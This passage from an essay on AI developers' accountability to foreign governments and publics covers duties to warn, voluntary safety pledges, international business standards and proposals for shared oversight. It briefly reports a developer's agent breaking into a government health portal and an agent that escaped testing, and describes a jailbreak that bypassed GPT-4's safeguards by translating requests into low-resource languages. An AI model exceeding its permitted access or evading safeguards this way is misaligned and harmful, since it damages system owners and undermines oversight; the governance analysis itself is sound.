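| Challenge the home order in court | One of Anthropic's customers | The order ended first |

Anthropic had a lot of leverage in its talks. It had customers at major American companies, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter. A smaller developer might have waited much longer. Anthropic was also negotiating mainly to restore its whole business, of which ENISA's access was a small part. A company that needed a licence only to satisfy a foreign regulator would have less reason to push for one.

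A government that wants the information can succeed where companies can't if it has something to bargain with. For years Chinese authorities refused to let American inspectors read the files of auditors whose Chinese clients sold shares in New York. In 2020 the US passed a law threatening to remove those clients from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 the two governments agreed that inspectors could work in Hong Kong, and in December the American audit regulator said it had complete access. The EU could use access to its market in the same way, but this would probably have less effect on DeepSeek because anyone can download its models.

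Apple's dispute with Britain combined two of these options. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups in the UK, after the government had reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted backups. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, took up the matter and announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new demand limited to British users. Help from a home government may therefore narrow a foreign demand without ending it.

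Disclosing a summary is the least drastic course and probably suits most requests for documents. If US law barred the Delaware developer from sending the AI Office details of how its model finds software vulnerabilities, the company could still report which tests it ran, how the model scored and what safeguards it added. It could also apply for a licence to send the rest and give the office a copy of the application. The office might not be satisfied, but it would know what was missing and why. The company would also have evidence of good faith if the dispute reached a court.

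## Do developers owe foreign publics more than the law can compel?

Some foreign publics have more legal power over AI developers than others. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's test records, while the Canadian and Australian parliaments can usually only request them. A country where the developer has no customers, staff or money can't even threaten to bar it from the market, yet people there can still be harmed when a model goes wrong. If the developer owes those people anything, it must be for a reason other than their courts' power over it.

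### A say for everyone affected

Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, an idea known as the all-affected principle. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren 2017) traces the idea's appeal to the intuition that people without such a say are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. Democracies usually give a say only to the citizens of a territory. As Fung and Gray point out in their introduction to a book on the principle, this leaves affected outsiders with no democratic means of protecting their interests. An Australian, for example, can't vote for the people who write California's AI law.

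In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin considered how a democracy should decide who belongs to it. A vote can't settle the matter, because someone would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. Including everyone a decision affects doesn't solve the problem, because whom it affects depends on what the voters decide. Goodin concluded that the principle of including those affected must cover everyone whom any of the options might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

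Some critics accept this reasoning but conclude that the principle fails, because its supporters wanted it to set boundaries between democracies, and it cannot do that if it includes everybody. Others object that it would give people whom a decision barely affects power over those whose lives depend on it.

Both objections apply to a developer. If it tests hacking agents on computers that have some route to the internet, it might affect anyone with a website, and nobody thinks eight billion people should vote on its test plan. But a foreign committee that questions a developer wants an explanation, which is much less than a vote. Once a company has written down why its agent escaped, it can send the same account to twenty parliaments with little more work than sending it to one. The principle therefore supports answering foreigners more than it supports letting them decide. In *Democratically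 Binding*, Goodin (2011) also distinguished who may vote from what they may vote on, and thought that even an ideal democracy should limit what voters can decide.

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether people should have more votes on decisions that affect them more. One rule they consider would weight each person's vote by how much is at stake for them. Another, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, would give everyone the same total voting power to spread over decisions as they like. If the first rule were applied to hearings, a developer would spend the most time on the countries it has affected most. The second would give every parliament an equal allowance of the company's time, which would favor small countries like Iceland over large ones like India.

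Arash Abizadeh's 2008 version of the argument is that a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, he argued, so a state has no right to close its borders without giving foreigners a part in the decision. David Miller replied that keeping someone out of one country prevents them from doing only one thing and leaves them free to do many others. Other critics doubt that being coerced entitles a person to a democratic say.

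Abizadeh's argument gives foreign publics little claim against a developer, because selling a chatbot doesn't coerce anyone. It applies better to the developer's home government. When US officials barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they did it by threatening prosecution. Miller could answer that foreigners still had other models. Either way, the US government would owe them the justification, and Anthropic could only pass on what it had been told.

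### Answering to the market

A company that makes money in a country arguably owes something to the public there. Legislators often use this argument because it is easy to explain to voters and because most AI laws also reach foreign developers through their sales.

The argument proves less than legislators want. Customers who pay for a product have received it in return, and a company that pays local taxes and obeys local law can say it owes nothing more. The argument also ties the size of the duty to revenue, which gives odd results. OpenAI earned so little in Italy before its fine that it would have owed Italians almost nothing, although many of them used ChatGPT for free.

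The argument also doesn't cover countries where the developer sells nothing. OpenAI keeps its services out of China, so by this argument the Chinese public would have no claim on the company even if one of its agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers.

### Harm to people who never bought anything

International law recognises a duty to warn strangers of a danger, at least for states. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Three years later the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The court based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", and it didn't matter that Albania had no agreement with the crews.

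The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had noticed the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any country that an accident may physically affect, including countries that buy no electricity from that state.

These rules bind states, not AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to developers, because whoever knows of a danger that others can't see can often prevent harm with little effort by telling them. The Medicare portal incident is a good example, because no Australian had bought the unreleased model and only OpenAI knew about the break-in.

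A duty to warn is clearest when the developer knows who is in danger. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon endangers people everywhere, so the developer has no particular hospital or ministry to warn. For risks like this, the most a developer can do is publish what it has found and what it is doing about it, leaving out details that would help someone cause the harm.

Developers also owe an explanation, but it can wait longer than a warning. Jason Kwon defended OpenAI's delay by saying the company wanted more facts. That is a good reason to delay an explanation but a poor one to delay a warning, because a website's owner can change passwords without knowing why an agent got in.

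| Argument | Whom the developer would owe | Does it cover a country where the developer sells nothing? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle | Anyone its decisions might affect | Yes | Explanations, and perhaps a hearing for those it has affected most |
| Profit | The public of each market | No | Answers roughly in proportion to sales |
| Harm | People its models have injured or endangered | Yes | Prompt warning, then an explanation |

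The argument from harm is the hardest to resist, because it relies on a duty most people already accept between strangers. But it is narrow, and wouldn't oblige Sam Altman to fly to Canberra to discuss copyright or data centres' water use.

### What developers promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The total had reached twenty by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

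Frontier AI companies have promised less information to foreign publics than to their home governments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits its signatories to public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should share more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", which a footnote defines as the governments of the countries where the companies are headquartered.

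The word "including" leaves room for a foreign regulator or testing institute, but the company decides whom to trust. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the questions this wording leaves open. The commitments don't mention parliaments or promise to tell a foreign government about an incident on its territory.

By late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework and six, including France's Mistral, had published nothing comparable. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts those two as failures and finds that eight of the twenty had broken the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

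The published frameworks don't commit companies to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

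Low scores were predictable, because AI companies have had only a few years to develop habits that airlines built over decades, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The wording is a bigger problem for outsiders. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, so a legislator in another country couldn't prove that a company had broken its word. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary pledges, which found that companies had done best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models' weights.

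In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro to try to hold Google to the Seoul commitments. Google had published a six-page document about the model three weeks after its release (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google had given the institute the model only after release, so its reply was technically correct but not very reassuring.

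The promise to stop has weakened most. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that had committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that the level of risk depends on what every developer does, so it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. In July reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

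Anthropic's reason is serious, and the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they openly explain why. But the governments that hosted the summit had announced the promise publicly, and the companies could withdraw it without asking anyone.

Developers have since made more precise promises at home. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. The companies now have until 31 December to set up safety teams and arrange outside evaluations, and until 31 January 2027 to establish internal controls and independent review committees. In Britain, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" in early December, after talks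 that began with an invitation from King Charles. They promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but nobody yet knows whether the principles bind them to anything (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The White House deadlines have no known penalty either, but an outsider could tell whether a company had missed one.

### Standards for every multinational

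General standards for international business are more demanding of developers than the Seoul commitments are. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company should avoid harming people's rights wherever it operates, and should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products even if it didn't contribute to it. These responsibilities apply whether or not the local government enforces its own laws. A company should also consult people it might affect, report publicly on severe risks, and help put right any harm it has caused.

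The principles protect people because they are at risk, whether or not they are customers, so they support a duty to warn even in countries where a developer sells nothing. They also allow companies to keep legitimate commercial secrets. Google, Meta and Microsoft have publicly committed to the principles, but no court enforces them, and they don't require anyone to testify.

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which about fifty governments support, have similar content and a complaints procedure. Since the 2023 revision, their advice on checking for harm has also covered the development and use of new technology, including AI. Each government must run a national contact point that hears complaints and offers mediation. An Australian group could complain in Canberra about OpenAI, and the Australian office could involve its American counterpart because the United States also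 supports the guidelines. China doesn't, so there would be no Chinese office to involve in a complaint about DeepSeek.

A contact point can't compel anyone to take part. Activists complained to the British one that Bahrain had used Gamma International's surveillance software against them. In 2015 it found that Gamma had fallen short of the guidelines on human rights, but it couldn't establish whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain, because the company wouldn't say. The procedure still gave people in Bahrain, who had bought nothing from Gamma, a formal finding from a government office in the company's home country.

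The G7's code of conduct for AI developers, from its 2023 Hiroshima Process, addresses the question more directly. Its principles, in a text from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, call for both internal and independent external testing. They also ask developers to work towards sharing information about incidents with governments in general, not just their own. Developers can report on how they follow the code through the OECD, which regards the reports as a sign of a shift towards voluntary transparency. The OECD may be right, but each company describes its own conduct and can leave out what it prefers not to discuss.

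Developers also publish their own policies, mostly on narrower matters. OpenAI and Anthropic explain how they respond to government requests for user data and publish how many they receive. Police can use these policies to learn how to get a user's conversations, but the policies don't help a committee find out why a model failed. Since June 2025, OpenAI has had a policy on reporting flaws it finds in other people's software. It had no comparable policy to follow when its own agent got into the Medicare portal, and it promised to notify victims at once only when Kwon testified.

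### The case for saying no

The United Nations has 193 member states, nearly all with a national legislature. If each legislature called a developer to one hearing a year, the developer would have to send a witness to almost four a week, without counting regional parliaments. A large company could perhaps manage this with a department of professional witnesses, but they would know about as little as the witnesses legislators already complain about.

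Requests to appear before foreign parliaments are not yet a burden on developers. Only a handful of foreign committees are known to have asked OpenAI or Anthropic to appear in person in 2026. But routinely accepting would encourage more requests, and a company that had to choose among them would probably favour its biggest markets. It would be fairer to choose by how seriously each country has been affected, so a country whose health system a developer's agent has entered should come before a larger one with only a general interest.

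Some hearings are also theatre, as Mark Zuckerberg's meeting in Brussels and the elevator pitch in Sydney showed. A company could reasonably prefer written questions, although Facebook's replies to the British committee showed how easily written answers can avoid the point. The performance also has some value, since Kwon's apology would have meant less in a letter.

A more serious risk is that confidential documents given to a foreign parliament could become public. A developer's lawyers can point to the Commons committee that published Facebook's sealed emails. An AI developer's documents might show how it guards its model's weights or which requests get past its safeguards. This is a good argument for giving sensitive records to a regulator with a legal duty to protect them, as the AI Act does, and for limiting a committee's questions to decisions and dates. It doesn't justify silence about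 an incident, because a developer whose agent broke into a website has no good reason to hide that from the website's owner.

The most principled objection is that a company's home institutions should oversee it. They have subpoenas, courts and expert staff, and the company's managers can vote for or against the people who run those institutions. Home oversight can also help foreigners. For example, California's lawsuit against OpenAI may help Australians.

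But home institutions don't have to care about foreigners, as Britain found when it asked for an exemption from the June order on Anthropic's models. A government might also prefer other countries not to know what its companies' models can do. Home oversight is a reason for a developer to avoid duplicating work, and for foreign regulators to rely on American findings when they can get them. It doesn't justify a developer turning away a foreign government that has received no findings.

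### Governments that censor and persecute

A general duty to cooperate with foreign authorities would also cover governments that use information against their own people. Russia and India have both put pressure on foreign technology companies through the companies' local staff.

In July 2021 Russia passed a law requiring foreign websites with more than 500,000 daily users in the country to open an office there. Companies that didn't could lose the right to advertise or have their services slowed or blocked. Critics called such rules "hostage-taking laws". Russian officials could already put pressure on companies that had staff in the country. That September, on the first day of parliamentary elections, Apple and Google removed an app that supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny were using to coordinate votes. Press reports said officials had threatened to prosecute the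 companies' employees in Russia, some of them by name.

India is a democracy with independent courts, but its officials have used similar pressure. In February 2021 the government ordered Twitter to block more than a thousand accounts during protests by farmers, and warned that its staff could go to prison. Twitter blocked many of the accounts within India but refused to act against journalists, activists and politicians. New rules that month required large platforms to appoint a compliance officer living in India who could be criminally liable for the company's failures. In May police visited Twitter's offices, which were empty because of the pandemic, after it labelled a ruling-party spokesman's post as manipulated. In June police in Uttar Pradesh summoned the head of Twitter India over a video, but a court in another state protected him.

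In 2020 Turkey passed a law requiring large platforms to appoint a local representative or have their sites slowed by up to 90%. Most of the big companies gave in within months.

These laws resemble the rules on local representatives in the EU, South Korea and Brazil. One difference is that the AI Act provides for fines on the company, while Russian officials threatened employees with prison. But British law also allows the prosecution of managers who withhold information from Ofcom, and X accused a Brazilian judge of threatening to arrest its representative. Whether the law requires an office matters less than what officials demand and whether a court can overrule them.

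The Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, human rights organisations, investors and academics founded in 2008, wrote tests for government demands to remove content or hand over users' data. Its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Under the tests, a restriction on expression or privacy should have a basis in law, serve a legitimate purpose recognised in international human rights law, and go no further than necessary. A company should ask for the demand in writing, with its legal basis and the name of the responsible official, and should interpret it narrowly. If the demand is still too broad or unlawful, the company can ask the government to change it, go to court, or seek help from its home government and human rights groups.

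Requests about a developer's safety are a different kind of demand, but the tests adapt fairly well. These four requests are invented.

| Request | Basis in law | Legitimate purpose | Narrow enough | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A health regulator asks why the model gave dangerous advice about medicines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answer in full |
| A parliamentary committee asks for every internal email about safety | Only if it can issue a summons | Yes | No | Offer the records of particular decisions |
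| An interior ministry asks who used the model to plan a protest | Perhaps | No | No | Refuse, and publish the refusal if that is safe for staff |
| A military agency asks how the model breaks into hospital software | Perhaps | Doubtful | No | Refuse, and report the flaws to the software's makers |

The first two requests are about the company, while the last two are about other people, whom the answers could hurt. Limiting a duty to explain to the developer's own conduct and products removes most of the objection about abusive governments. But a censor could still ask how a developer filters political topics, which is a question about the product, in the hope of getting better filters.

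Developers could also misuse the tests, since they would be judging the legitimacy of the officials who question them. X called a Brazilian court's orders censorship, while the court's supporters considered them ordinary law enforcement. If developers published each refusal with their reasons, outsiders could judge it. The Global Network Initiative has independent assessors review its members' conduct. The duty to warn should still apply after a refusal. If an AI agent copies patient records from a hospital in a dictatorship, the developer can tell the hospital without telling the secret police, although the hospital might tell them.

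### Sharing the work

Several parliaments could question a company together, an approach Damian Collins and Bob Zimmer promoted in 2018 with the International Grand Committee. A joint hearing would have saved effort in October 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered similar questions in Sydney and London a week apart. It would also let members from small countries use the research of larger countries.

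The main weakness of a joint hearing is that committees with no power to compel a foreign witness don't gain it by sitting together. Zuckerberg stayed away from the joint hearing too. Time is also short when two dozen members want to ask questions.

Developers would save more work if regulators shared a single incident report. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called on governments to share reports of serious safety incidents (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories. The developer whose agent breaks into the systems of a hospital group in four countries might then fill in one form instead of several.

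The weakness is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). American authorities are likely to hold the most useful reports, and so far the signatories can offer only their own in return. Countries would also have to agree on what to report, which is hard when California's law doesn't cover a theft of patient records unless it causes deaths or enormous damage.

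Mutual recognition would mean that one regulator accepts safety tests supervised by another. Governments have moved gradually towards it since the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that 27 governments and the EU agreed there to develop compatible safety tests. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of coordination. Their testing institutes then formed a network. Its mission statement, which the Canadian government published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, provides for joint tests and for sharing results "as appropriate".

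Sharing a test result doesn't mean that other countries will accept it. Chemicals regulators accept each other's results under an OECD system dating from 1981, so a manufacturer can test a substance once for many countries. This works because the regulators agreed on how to run each test and inspect the laboratories. AI evaluators have no such agreement, and their tests go out of date quickly and may miss local problems. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards about 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. South Africa would have learned little about that weakness from an English-speaking institute's result.

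An international inspectorate is the most ambitious proposal. The 21 countries want UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI passes agreed thresholds. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier models can be verified, reported and independently audited. Support also comes from more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies, who called in July for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*).

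Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed something more modest, a standards body led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release (Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Developers might then face one set of tests instead of many, but foreign publics would have another American institution to trust unless their governments had seats on its board.

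Inspectors need the host country's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under agreements with the states concerned, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002. An AI inspectorate would depend above all on the consent of the United States and China, neither of which signed the September call. Signatories to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) accepted in November that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, but that is easier to agree on than inspections.

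Countries without frontier developers could start smaller by pooling their testers to examine the models sold in their own markets, and could require developers to cooperate in exchange for access to those markets. They still couldn't examine a model before its release or inside a laboratory in California, and the arrangement wouldn't cover open weights that a developer had already released.
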